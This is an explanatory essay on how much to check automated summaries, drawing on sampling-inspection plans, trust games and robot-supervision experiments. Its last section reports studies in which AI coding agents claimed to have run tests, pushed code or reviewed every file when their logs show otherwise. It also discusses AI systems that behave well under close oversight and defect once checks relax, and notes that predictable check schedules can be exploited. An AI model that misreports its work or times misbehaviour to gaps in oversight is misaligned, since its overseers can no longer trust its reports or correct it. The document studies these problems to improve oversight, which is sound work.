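A short run without incident proves very little about safety, because a single attempt can go well at almost any level of danger. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in May 2015. The track workers had walked back from their site earlier with trains still running, and nothing had happened, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch.

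By this measure, the JPL participants stopped checking far too soon, since the number using the toggle as a check fell from eight to none within three scenarios. But the formula assumes that each summary has a new chance of being wrong, and much of what those participants were checking was fixed. The panel's encoding is the same in every scenario, so a newcomer who has learned from one press what a blank cell means would learn nothing more about it from 58 more presses.

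Each value on the screen doesn't count as a separate check either. One press of the toggle can reveal dozens of matching pairs, but the same few lines of software compared them all, so a fault in those lines could affect every pair. The table is a better guide when errors occur only some of the time, as with an automated system that has to diagnose a new fault each time.

### When a check is worth its cost

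Even a poorly tested display may not be worth checking if its errors do little harm. A check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the probability that the summary is wrong, d is the probability that the check would detect the error, L is the loss that detection would prevent, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a check takes one minute and always detects an error, and an undetected error wastes 300 minutes. Checking then pays as long as p is above 1 in 300. An operator who doesn't know p can start with a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean checks, the rates that would make such a run unlikely count for less, and the expected error rate is

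∫p(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>dp / ∫(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>dp = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Checking pays while 300/(n + 2) is more than 1, which holds until about 298 clean checks.

That number depends heavily on the starting assumption. A uniform prior implies that a new display is wrong half the time on average, which is too pessimistic for most professional software. If the operator had good reason to expect an error rate of about 1%, with similar uncertainty, checking would be worthwhile until about 200 checks had found no errors. An operator who expected an error rate of 1 in 300 or less from the start would not benefit from checking at all.

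The rule also leaves out what the operator learns from checking. Finding an error protects the operator now and warns that later summaries may be wrong too. If the operator will use the display thousands of times, it is worth checking somewhat beyond the point where the immediate benefit of a check equals the effort it takes.

The time a check takes and the loss it could prevent matter just as much. If pressing a toggle took two seconds instead of a minute, with the same 300-minute loss and uniform prior, checking would be worthwhile until almost 9,000 checks had come back clean. In the JPL trial, the robots were simulated, so L was close to zero and participants had little reason to keep pressing the toggle once they understood the panel.

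Most people at a console would not do this arithmetic, and their intuitions may mislead them. Moray's review found that people give too much weight to early events in a series and are reluctant to change their minds in response to later evidence. Someone whose first few checks find no errors may therefore settle on too low an estimate of the error rate.

### Checks that miss some errors

Even a complete check caught the wrong AutoCAMS diagnosis at most about 69% of the time. If a check detects an error with probability d, a clean result can mean that the summary was right or that the operator missed the error. The probability of n clean checks becomes (1 − pd)<sup>n</sup>, and the upper bound becomes

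p = (1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>)/d.

After 59 checks that find no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the display's error rate is 5% for a checker who catches every error, about 7% for one who catches 69% of errors, and 10% for one who catches half. Three such checks by someone who catches half of errors can't rule out any error rate at that confidence level, because even a display that was always wrong would pass all three one time in eight.

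Poor detection makes each check less useful, which is a reason to stop earlier, but it also makes a clean record less reassuring, which is a reason to continue. In the one-minute example these effects almost exactly cancel. The operator can use clean checks to estimate the product pd, the rate at which checks find errors, and the cost rule depends on the same product. A person who catches half the errors should therefore stop after about 298 clean checks, just as a perfect checker should. But the expected error rate at that point is 1 in 150, twice what it would be for a perfect checker.

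At that point, more checks of the same quality no longer save more time than they take, even though the display may still be wrong too often. A better check might. If a one-minute check against a second, independent source raised d from 0.5 to 1, it would prevent an average loss of two minutes per use.

Checks cannot detect some errors, such as the faulty battery gauge whose reading every robot had stored. For these errors d is zero, so a record of clean checks is no evidence against them.

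### Why the rate should not fall to zero

So far we have assumed that p is constant, so each clean check adds to the evidence from earlier ones. But real systems change, as the navigation system on the *Royal Majesty* did when its antenna cable came loose, and clean checks made before the change then lose their value.

A simple model shows how much checking this possibility justifies. Suppose a summary is always right until some change makes it always wrong, and the chance of that change is h at each use. Nobody notices unless they check, and once they do, they repair the fault. If the operator checks a random fraction f of uses, an average of 1/f − 1 wrong summaries will get through before the first check. The average cost per use is roughly

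fc + hL(1/f − 1),

where the first term is the cost of checking and the second is the loss from errors. The total is smallest when

f = √(hL/c).

If a check takes one minute, a missed error loses 300 minutes, and the system changes once in every 30,000 uses, the operator does best to check one use in ten. Checking then takes an average of 0.1 minutes per use, and errors lose another 0.09. Checking every use would take one minute per use. Without any checks, the operator would lose no time until the change, then 300 minutes per use afterwards.

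Because of the square root, the best checking rate falls slowly as the system becomes more dependable. If changes were 100 times rarer, the operator should still check one use in a hundred. The rate reaches zero only if the system cannot change. Checking can also stop when the operator has few uses left, or when errors would soon show up in some other way.

Factories also had to decide when they could stop checking goods on a production line. Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, credits H. F. Dodge with the first plan for this, in 1943. Dodge's plan was meant to keep the share of accepted items that were defective below a chosen limit. It applies only where inspection does not destroy the item, and opening the data behind a summary leaves the data intact.

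*A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) sets out the procedure. The inspector checks every item until i in a row have passed, then checks only a fraction f of the items. If a checked item is defective, the inspector goes back to checking every item until another i in a row have passed.

Take i = 50 and f = 0.1, and suppose 1% of summaries are wrong. It takes an average of 65 checks to get 50 clean ones in a row. The operator then samples one summary in ten and finds an error after about 1,000 summaries, having checked 100 of them. In each cycle the operator has checked about 165 of 1,065 summaries, or 16%. The general formula is

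share checked = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)<sup>i</sup>].

If the operator corrects every error found, the share of all summaries that are wrong and get through is p times the share left unchecked:

| Error rate of the display | Share of summaries checked | Errors that get through, as a share of all summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

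The plan adjusts the amount of checking to what the checks find, so the operator doesn't need to know the error rate in advance. Fewer errors get through at an error rate of 10% than at 4%, because at 10% the operator is almost always checking everything. The worst case is close to 4%, where about 2.2% get through.

An operator who checks only a sample of summaries takes longer to notice when the display becomes less reliable. If a display that has been perfect starts to be wrong 10% of the time, an operator who checks one summary in ten will find an error after about 100 summaries, having missed about nine others. If the operator overlooks half the errors in the summaries they check, the wait doubles.

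The 2.2% limit also assumes statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as every item having the same probability of being defective, independent of the others. Summaries often violate this assumption, for example when a robot behind a hill sends bad data for ten minutes. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that without statistical control the plan still guarantees a limit, but a different one.

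The limit can be much looser in an extreme case. Suppose every summary is right while the operator checks everything, and every summary is wrong once the operator starts to sample. After 50 clean checks, an average of nine wrong summaries get through before the operator checks one and finds the error. The cycle then repeats, so on average nine out of every 60 summaries, or 15%, are uncaught errors. A machine would produce this pattern only by coincidence, but a person or program that benefits from the errors might produce it deliberately.

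### When behaviour depends on being checked

The MOSAIC Viewer panel makes the same comparison whether or not anyone presses the toggle, but a seller, a contractor or a program that serves someone else's interests may behave differently when nobody is looking. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models this situation as a repeated game in which trusting a partner means checking on them less. One of its examples is an online sales assistant that could recommend what suits the customer or what profits the seller.

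In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they earn 1 each, and if both defect they earn nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2, while the cooperator loses 1. It costs 0.25 to find out what the other player did. The model includes five strategies:

- Always cooperate, without checking.
- Always defect, without checking.
- Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move and so has to check every round.
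- Trust-based cooperation, which starts as tit-for-tat. Once the partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the player cooperates and checks only one round in four, at random. If a check reveals a defection, the player goes back to tit-for-tat for good.
- Trust-based defection, which cooperates until the partner has come to trust it and then always defects.

Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players each spend 12.5 on checking, while two trust-based cooperators each spend about 3.7 and cooperate just as much. But a trust-based defector can exploit a trust-based cooperator for an average of four rounds before a check reveals the defection.

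Han and colleagues simulated these strategies in a population of 100 players, who tend to copy whoever earns more. Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when each check reduced a player's payoff by between 0 and about 0.3. When the reduction was very large, players who always defected dominated. In short games with very high stakes, trust-based defectors dominated because one betrayal earned more than the cooperation before it. Trust was viable at higher stakes when games were longer.

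Except when checks were free, trust-based cooperation did best at an intermediate rate of checking. Checking too rarely removes most of the penalty for cheating. If the truster checks one round in four, a partner who defects after winning trust earns about 10 over 50 rounds, compared with about 46 for one who keeps cooperating. If the truster checks only one round in 25, the defection lasts about 21 rounds and the defector earns about 45, compared with 49 for a cooperator.

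Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, extended the model to games with less temptation to defect. Cutting the checks from one round in four to one in 25 reduced cooperation in the original game but increased it in the milder ones. They also let players make accidental mistakes. Tit-for-tat players notice every slip and retaliate, which can set off a long series of defections, while trusters overlook the slips that happen when they aren't checking. Checking less therefore has a benefit besides saving effort, but only where the response to an error does more harm than the error. That isn't the case when an operator finds a wrong battery reading and corrects it.

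These results describe imitation in a simulated population and don't show how people behave at a console, but there is some evidence that people act similarly. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment in which investors had to pay to see what their partners had done. The investors checked less when it cost more, and also less in later rounds.

If behaviour depends on being checked, clean checks no longer bound the error rate of the unchecked cases. A trust-based defector would pass every check during the trial period, and the cost rule would then tell the operator to relax at exactly the wrong time. The operator needs a rate that makes cheating unprofitable. If cheating gains G each time and being caught costs K, cheating doesn't pay as long as

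f × d × K > G.

If K is 20 times G, the operator has to check more than 5% of cases when every check detects cheating, or more than 10% when half of them do. The formula does not include the number of past clean checks, because the checking may be the only reason the record is good. Bushman and Kanodia (1996), in *A Note on Strategic Sampling in Agencies*, treat the design of such samples, whose main purpose is to deter bad behaviour, as a separate problem and weigh the gains from extra sampling against its cost.

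The checks also have to be unpredictable. Han and colleagues assume that trust-based defectors know exactly when their partner will start to trust them, which they describe as the worst case for cooperation. They advise trusters not to reveal when this will happen. Dodge's plan uses a fixed count of 50, so it would be easy to exploit if the other side knew the number. Perret and colleagues compare trust-based defectors to AI systems that might behave well under close oversight and pursue other goals once it relaxes. They suggest extending the model to study how to audit such systems.

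In the model by Perret and colleagues, a player who discovers a betrayal never trusts that partner again, whereas Dodge's inspector goes back to checking less after another 50 clean items. Perret and colleagues think letting trust recover could allow more cooperation over time. It could also give exploiters a second chance, though they would first have to behave well for another long period.

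## What does too little trust in a summary cost?

Someone who trusts a summary less than it deserves pays mainly in attention, and the fan-out formula gives an idea of how much. An operator who needs 10 seconds with each robot, when each can run alone for 50, can look after six. Suppose the operator doubts a status summary that is in fact sound, and spends another 10 seconds per visit comparing it with the robot's own readings. Interaction time doubles, so

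FO = 50/20 + 1 = 3.5,

and the operator can now look after only three. With six, each robot would wait 100 seconds between visits, twice as long as it can safely run alone. Under-trust is therefore a failure of oversight in its own right, because an operator who is busy rechecking a sound summary may miss an event elsewhere.

The formula probably understates the effect of too little trust because it leaves out waiting time, and every needless check lengthens the queue of problems waiting for the operator. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Cummings and colleagues that added waiting time to the formula, counting both the time problems spend in the queue and the time the operator needs to understand each new one. This cut the number of vehicles one person could manage by 36% to 67%.

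### Needless intervention

Operators who doubt a system may also take over when they should leave it alone. Nam, Li and colleagues, in *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, describe under-reliance as unnecessary intervention that reduces efficiency. Swarm robots follow simple local rules, such as matching their neighbours' headings, and need time to settle into a new pattern. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, discusses this need to wait as "neglect benevolence". An operator who sends a second command too soon may interrupt a manoeuvre that was about to succeed.

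In the experiment by Nam and colleagues, 20 people supervised 32 simulated robots searching for 100 hidden targets. In some trials they steered the swarm, in others it steered itself, and in the rest control could pass back and forth. They rated their trust on a scale from −10 to +10 as they went. Their trust was lower when they stepped in to correct the swarm's heading than at other times (4.8 against 5.1 in the trials they steered, and 3.4 against 4.0 in the trials with shared control).

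These gaps are small, and the statistical test makes them look more certain than they are. The software logged 60 readings a second, and the analysis treated more than a million readings from 20 people as if they were independent.

Trust also correlated only weakly with how well the search was going, with average correlations between −0.08 and 0.14 depending on who was steering. In the trials people steered, they tended to make corrections when the robots' headings were more scattered. In an earlier experiment by the same group, trust had followed the swarm's appearance more closely than its results. People may therefore intervene when a swarm looks untidy, even if it is searching well.

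Still, the participants had good reason to prefer being in control. They found 74 targets on average when they steered the swarm, 66 with shared control and 56 when the swarm steered itself, which was also the condition they trusted least. Low trust is under-trust only if the system would have done at least as well without the person's help.

### Showing every robot or the whole group

Roundtree and colleagues' experiment suggests how much operators can lose by watching every robot instead of a summary. One display showed all 800 aircraft as moving coloured marks. The summary display showed each of the four collectives as a box divided into quarters, one for each stage of a decision. Each quarter brightened as more of the collective's aircraft reached that stage. The summary display also showed each candidate site as a square, coloured to indicate the site's value and support.

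The analysis covered 56 people, 28 for each display. While helping the collectives choose sites, the participants answered questions such as which collectives were investigating a particular site.

| | Every aircraft | Group summary |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that picked the best site | 75% | 88% |
| The same, with no operator | 74% | 75% |
| Average time per decision | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
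| Questions answered correctly | 65% | 90% |

Without an operator, the collectives picked the best site about three times in four. Operators who saw every aircraft raised that rate by about one percentage point, and those with the summary raised it by 14. But many of the wrong choices were nearly as good as the best site. The chosen sites had an average value of 92 out of 100 with the summary and 90 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

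The two groups were also at different universities and used different software and screens, so the display may not explain the whole gap. They scored similarly on a test of spatial reasoning, so a large difference in ability is less likely.

However, people who used the summary reported significantly more mental demand. Each site's square showed how much support the site had from the collective that supported it most, but not which collective that was. If two collectives were in range, the operator had to open a window of figures to find out. Sixteen of the 24 questions depended on such windows, so the 90% score reflects using the summary with details on demand and is little evidence of how people would do with the summary alone.

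The details sometimes seem to have prompted needless commands. After an operator told a collective to abandon a site, the window could still show some support for it, because a few aircraft had lost contact with their hub and never received the order. Roundtree and colleagues think this led some operators to repeat the order, although giving it once was enough. Most operators rarely or never did this, but for at least one the rate reached 25% in the harder trials.

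They suggest that the window show zero support as soon as the order goes out. That would discourage repeat orders, but it would also hide the lost aircraft. A label such as "abandoned, 4 aircraft still out" would avoid both problems.

Walker tested a much sparser summary of 256 simulated robots. It consisted of an ellipse around the swarm, a smaller ellipse around its middle half, and a cross at the centre. The swarm has to transmit only 34 numbers to update this display, compared with 768 to show every robot's position and heading.

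In one of Walker's experiments, 26 people watched a swarm for 30 seconds and drew the area they thought it would end up covering. The score was the overlap between the drawn area and the real one, divided by the total area the two covered. People averaged about the same with the ellipses (51.2%) as with every robot on the screen (50.5%). In another experiment, 21 people steered the swarm around obstacles to a goal, and they weren't significantly faster with either display.

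The ellipses' one clear weakness was that they didn't show which way the robots were facing. When the simulation paused and people had to estimate the swarm's average heading, those with the ellipses made larger errors than those who could see every robot.

Participants in both experiments tended to rank the full display as the most helpful, but in the steering experiment, people did not do better with the displays they preferred. This looks like a mild form of under-trust, in which people want details that don't help them with the task. The extra detail did them no harm in a simulation, but over a weak radio link the full display would need more than 20 times as much data.

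Walker also tried a compromise that drew a few real robots, up to eight from the edge of the swarm, but people took longer to reach the goal with it than with any other display.

A summary is more useful to the operator than the details when the decision is about the group and the summary includes the information the decision depends on. The ellipses gave operators what they needed to judge the swarm's position, but not its heading. The details are more useful for a question about one robot, or about anything the designer left out of the summary.

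### When a closer look is worth the delay

The drone-image experiment by Abioye and colleagues measured what people lose by looking closer. A blurry picture presents the same choice as a summary, between acting on a rough version and waiting for a better one, although it doesn't combine many readings. Two groups each had 16 minutes to judge images of possible casualties, and the group that could request sharper pictures did so for 311 of the 656 images it judged.

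| | Blurry images only | Could request sharper ones |
|---|---|---|
| Images judged | 720 | 656 |
| Judged correctly | 73% | 87% |
| Real casualties dismissed | 83 | 49 |
| Other objects reported as casualties | 113 | 37 |

The group that could request sharper images made less than half as many mistakes but did not find more of the casualties. Each request meant waiting for a drone to fly out and back, so people got through fewer images. They dismissed fewer real casualties but never reached some others. In the two scenarios they found 63% and 58% of casualties, compared with 66% and 60% for the group without the option, and the difference was not significant.

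The clearer benefit was that they reported only a third as many false casualties. This matters much more when there is only one rescue team than when there are plenty. Abioye and colleagues suggest favouring speed at the start of a mission and shifting towards accuracy as rescue teams are used up.

People also seem to have chosen sensibly which images to check. They were right about 86% of the images they accepted without a second look, compared with 73% for the group that had to accept every image, probably because they accepted the easy images and sent the drone back for the hard ones. Rechecking everything would have taken many more flights, and if the remaining images were easy, those flights would have improved accuracy less than the ones people chose to make.

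The workload in the experiment made less difference than the researchers expected. People reported similar levels of trust and effort whether the scenario had 8 images or 12.

### When some of the robots fail

A swarm can lose some robots and still do its job, so an operator who gives up on the whole swarm after a small loss trusts it too little. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions*, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues tested how people respond to such losses. In each of six trials, 23 people watched 256 simulated robots search for targets. After a minute, between 5% and 50% of the robots failed, and a panel displayed a notice of the failure. Participants could then change the swarm's heading once, at any time, and earned ten cents for each target found.

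On a five-point scale, people rated the swarm's trustworthiness at 3.7 when 5% of the robots had failed and 3.1 when half had. After the smallest loss they waited an average of 33 seconds before stepping in, and after the largest, 14 seconds. Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither the ratings nor the waiting times varied significantly with the size of the loss. The pandemic had cut recruitment short, and waiting times varied greatly from person to person. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it is poor evidence that people ignore failures.

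An earlier experiment by Capiola and colleagues did find that people were less willing to rely on a swarm when more of its robots had failed. Those participants all watched the same six recordings. In the later experiment, each person's command changed what the swarm did next, which made the trials harder to compare.

How long people waited had no clear relationship to their trust ratings or their stated willingness to rely on the swarm. The AutoCAMS students' reported trust was also a poor guide to their behavior.

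Drawing every robot may not help operators judge how many have failed. In another of Walker's experiments, 72 people watched videos of 2,048 robots and tried to recognize how the swarm was moving, for example whether it was gathering at a point or spreading out. On average, they could still do this when about 85% of the robots were moving at random. Several said they had deliberately unfocused their eyes or avoided staring at single robots. Looking this way helps people see a pattern, but it makes the robots that don't fit the pattern hard to count. Operators who need to know how many robots have failed would probably do better with a summary that gives the number.

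### How alerts redirect attention

Alerts show operators which robot needs attention, so they don't have to keep checking the rest. Bahodi and colleagues tested this with 21 people, mostly students, who watched three or six simulated robots follow winding paths on a map. Every five seconds the software sent a robot off course. If nobody intervened within six seconds, the robot either returned to its path or stopped. In half of the trials, a warning icon also appeared next to the robot's name in a list beside the map.

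The alerts helped most with six robots. The median number of robots that stopped completely fell from two to zero, and people redirected stray robots about two seconds sooner. With three robots, people redirected strays about one second sooner, and the number of stops did not change significantly.

The alerts also changed where people looked. More than half of the participants said that, with alerts, they used the map mainly to steer robots back to their paths. Some watched the robots at first but soon found it easier to wait for a warning. Waiting worked because every stray robot triggered an alert. If the software had missed a stray robot, people who had stopped watching the map would probably have been slow to notice.

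About 81% of participants said they tried to redirect stray robots themselves rather than wait to see whether the robots recovered. The scoring gave them good reason to step in unless another robot needed help more, so this doesn't necessarily show too little trust. A robot earned ten points a second on its path, five when it had strayed and none once it had stopped. Waiting the full six seconds therefore lost 30 points and risked a complete stop. One participant suggested showing the chance that each robot would recover on its own, which would help an operator decide which ones to leave.

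Under-trust was clearer when some participants became wary of robots that had strayed more than once. One wanted to stop such a robot permanently, accepting the lost points to avoid giving it more attention. But the software chose at random which robots strayed, so that robot was no more likely to stray again than any other.

### False alarms

People learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, and when faults are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. If π is the share of tests in which there is a real fault, s the share of faults that the software catches, and f the share of healthy tests that set off an alarm anyway, then

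share of alarms that are real = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f].

Suppose one test in 1,000 involves a real fault, and the software catches 95% of faults and gives a false alarm in 2% of healthy tests. In 10,000 tests, the operator gets about 209 alarms, and only nine or ten are real. An operator who dismisses them all will be right 95% of the time, and each false alarm makes it more tempting to dismiss the next alarm.

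Even though most of the alarms are false, an operator who ignores them could lose more time than it would take to check them. If checking an alarm takes one minute and a missed fault wastes 300 minutes, checking all 209 alarms takes about three and a half hours and saves more than 47 hours.

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the software raises an alarm. If the false-alarm rate in the example fell from 2% to 0.2%, about one alarm in three would be real. But with a stricter threshold, the software usually misses more faults or detects them later.

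A correct warning can seem false if it comes early. Bahodi and colleagues describe a driving study by Gupta and colleagues that compared early and late warnings of a skid. Drivers who got more early warnings had less confidence in the system. Gupta's group suggested that drivers took these warnings as a sign that the system couldn't recognize real danger. But a warning that comes too late is useless. An early warning may need to come with evidence, such as a falling measure of grip, because the driver can't yet feel the skid.

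The skid study measured confidence, not whether people ignored alarms. The closest evidence of a change in behaviour that Bahodi and colleagues cite concerns robots' mistakes rather than false alarms. The share of people willing to help a robot was 81.3% when they had seen no failures and 59.4% after they had seen it make two major errors.

It is harder to say how often too little trust leads people to abandon a display. Participants in these experiments used the display the researchers gave them, in sessions too short to show whether they would have kept using it at work.

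### Readers who want the source file

Some people who distrust a summary would rather have the document behind it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *VizCopilot* with 14 people who had used the workplace chatbot Microsoft 365 Copilot. Participants asked questions about a fictional company with about 10,000 emails, files, messages and calendar entries. They first used a chatbot that gave only written answers, then VizCopilot, which added a map of the company's documents, highlighted the ones the chatbot had used, summarized each topic, and let people open the files.

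People who doubted an answer from the plain chatbot had no good way to check it. They asked the same question several times to see if the answer changed, or reworded it to try to get closer to the original data. Lee and colleagues report that this took considerable time and generally didn't work. Getting the same answer again is weak evidence that it's right, since the chatbot may repeat its mistake. Doubt wastes the most effort when people can't see the underlying data, because they learn very little from checking.

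VizCopilot gave participants a better way to check, but some still distrusted its topic summaries. One said, "I just don't trust a summary", and wanted the system to point to the exact file that answered the question. Lee and colleagues don't say how many people felt this way or whether anyone refused to read the summaries.

The doubters had good reason to doubt the chatbot in one task, where participants had to find out who a particular employee was and the chatbot consistently merged people who shared a name. The documents it had retrieved looked relevant, so the problem was hard to see on the highlighted map. Ten of the 14 participants found the mistake by looking at the files. Practice may have helped a little, since everyone had used the plain chatbot first, but the files contained evidence that was missing from the written answer.

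For a question about one person, then, the file was more useful than the summary. For a question like "What has been done in marketing?", opening hundreds of files would take far too long, and the map was a quick way to see whether the chatbot had looked in the right places. But participants were less likely to check answers to questions that felt simple. "Who is Liam Johnson?" looks very simple, yet it was one of the questions where the chatbot mixed people up.

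## Do people check what AI agents report about their own work?

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands for a developer. When it finishes a job, it writes a message about what it did. In one real session from a public collection, that message included the claim "All tests pass." The session's action log, an automatic record of each step, contained twelve actions. The agent had read files and searched the tests but had not run them.

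*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' self-reports with their logs. Unlike MOSAIC Viewer's panel, such reports don't follow a fixed rule, so a few accurate ones are weak evidence that the next one will be accurate. If a report doesn't mention a step, the agent may have skipped it or done it without reporting it.

### How much of the work a self-report covers

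Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions in which developers worked on their own projects, 83% of them with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They split the agent's final message in each session into separate claims and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. On average, the claims referred to 9.4% of the actions.

They also asked how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. The "reader" was a language model, which saw only the report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading or editing a file. They scored the list with

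F<sub>1</sub> = 2 × correct actions / (actions listed + actions in the log),

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The average score was 0.20.

Both results mostly reflect how short the reports were. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, which can match at most 7% of the actions. Four accurate claims would score only 8/63 ≈ 0.13, close to the median of 0.14. A sentence such as "I updated the login page" may describe ten edits, but the method counts it as matching only one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report covering every action would be as long as the log.

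The share of the agent's actions that the reports covered hardly varied with how well the work had gone. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions. Nearly all reports are thin, so a developer can't treat a thin one as a sign of trouble.

### Claims that the log does not support

The report in the "All tests pass" session was inaccurate as well as short, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found similar cases. One agent wrote that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log ended with a command that only displays which files have changed. Another wrote that it had created a numbered request to merge its work, but it had only looked at existing records. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled operators while following a real signal, whereas these agents' claims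 matched no action.

To estimate how common such claims are, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first applied simple matching rules, for example by looking for a named file in the log. A language model judged the claims that the rules couldn't settle. Together they put the share of unsupported claims at 35%. The researchers then judged 99 of the model's cases by hand, without seeing its verdicts:

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
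|---|---|---|
| **Person: supported** | 29 | 7 |
| **Person: unsupported** | 37 | 26 |

The person and the model agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56%. Given how often each of them answered "supported", they would have agreed on about 45% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) ≈ 0.19,

where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers reported the failure and drew no conclusion from the 35% figure. The model had mostly erred in the agent's favour, so they consider 35% a lower bound.

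*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a better estimate from the same collection. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the work, and a second verified the judgments. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

That is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure. If 35% of claims were unsupported and were spread at random across reports, about 82% of four-claim reports would contain at least one (1 − 0.65<sup>4</sup>). Unsupported claims probably cluster in certain reports, which would narrow the gap. The standards also differed. Yang and colleagues did not count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent had run no test, and they left claims unresolved if the relevant evidence was missing.

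A separate analysis covered cases in which a user had challenged an agent's claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. Of the 339 claims that could be classified, 69% overstated success. One agent, asked to fix missing database tables, added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code had discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each began with a comment.

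Sorting out such a case took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the time users spent reading and thinking. The cases include only errors that someone noticed.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models file-review jobs, such as a security audit, and checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by this low standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%).

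| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs |
|---|---|
| Claimed to have read everything | 409 |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 |
| Admitted the gap | 152 |

Even if every agent that covered all the files had said so, only 366 claims of a complete review would have been true, compared with 409 false ones. At most 47% of the claims a developer might read were therefore true. Agents that made false claims missed defects planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

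Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, none of the 21 final reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the log. In all nine unsupported reports, the agent said the work was complete. With so few reports, the true rates are uncertain, but a developer with limited time would do better to check claims of success than admissions of failure.

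### Whether reports drift towards the plan

Agents often state a plan before they act. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether an agent that departs from its plan goes on to describe what it did or what it had intended. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of action types, such as read, write and execute. They then compared the sequences using LCS, the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, with gaps allowed:

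divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair index = [LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)] / |R|

Here |P| and |R| are the numbers of steps in the plan and the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, write a change and execute the tests. It reads twice, writes twice and stops, then reports that it wrote the change and executed the tests. The log contains two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1/3. The plan contains both reported steps, but the log contains only one, so the repair index is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

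In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index was higher in sessions where the work diverged more from the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55). In the sessions that diverged most, the typical report resembled the plan more than the actual work.

Part of that correlation results from how the index is calculated. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, including every step that the report shares with the plan, so the index cannot be above zero whatever the agent writes. As divergence grows, the index can take higher values.

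The labels may also have contributed. The researchers classified plans and reports by their wording, and log entries by the tool and command the agent had used. In the "All tests pass" session, they labelled the logged searches of the test files "execute", but would probably have labelled a sentence about searching files "read". An agent that planned to search the tests, searched them and reported this accurately could therefore get a divergence of 1 and a repair index of 1.

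The drift may well be real, since adjusting for the lengths of all three sequences barely changed the result. But the evidence is weaker than the correlation makes it look. If reports do drift toward the plan, people who compare the two will find that they match just when the agent has done something else.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Agents' reports contain enough errors to be worth checking, at least when the work matters. The largest body of evidence on how supervision changes with use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on records from Claude Code. At the time, the agent by default needed the user's permission to change files or run commands, but users could turn on auto-approval to skip this step.

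People with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved everything in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newcomers. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user stops it.

Anthropic sees the difference between new and experienced users as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. They interrupt more often than new users do, which suggests that they haven't simply stopped paying attention.

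Turning off permission prompts would by itself increase interruptions somewhat, because interrupting is then the only way to stop an unwanted action. But for this to explain the whole rise, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the rest, assuming that their habits within each mode stayed the same and that sessions had similar numbers of turns. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges.

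The analysis of auto-approval also compared different people. It covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised agents differently from the start.

Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of checking. In Anthropic's analysis, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others interrupted because they had all the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. These figures don't measure how many errors users overlooked.

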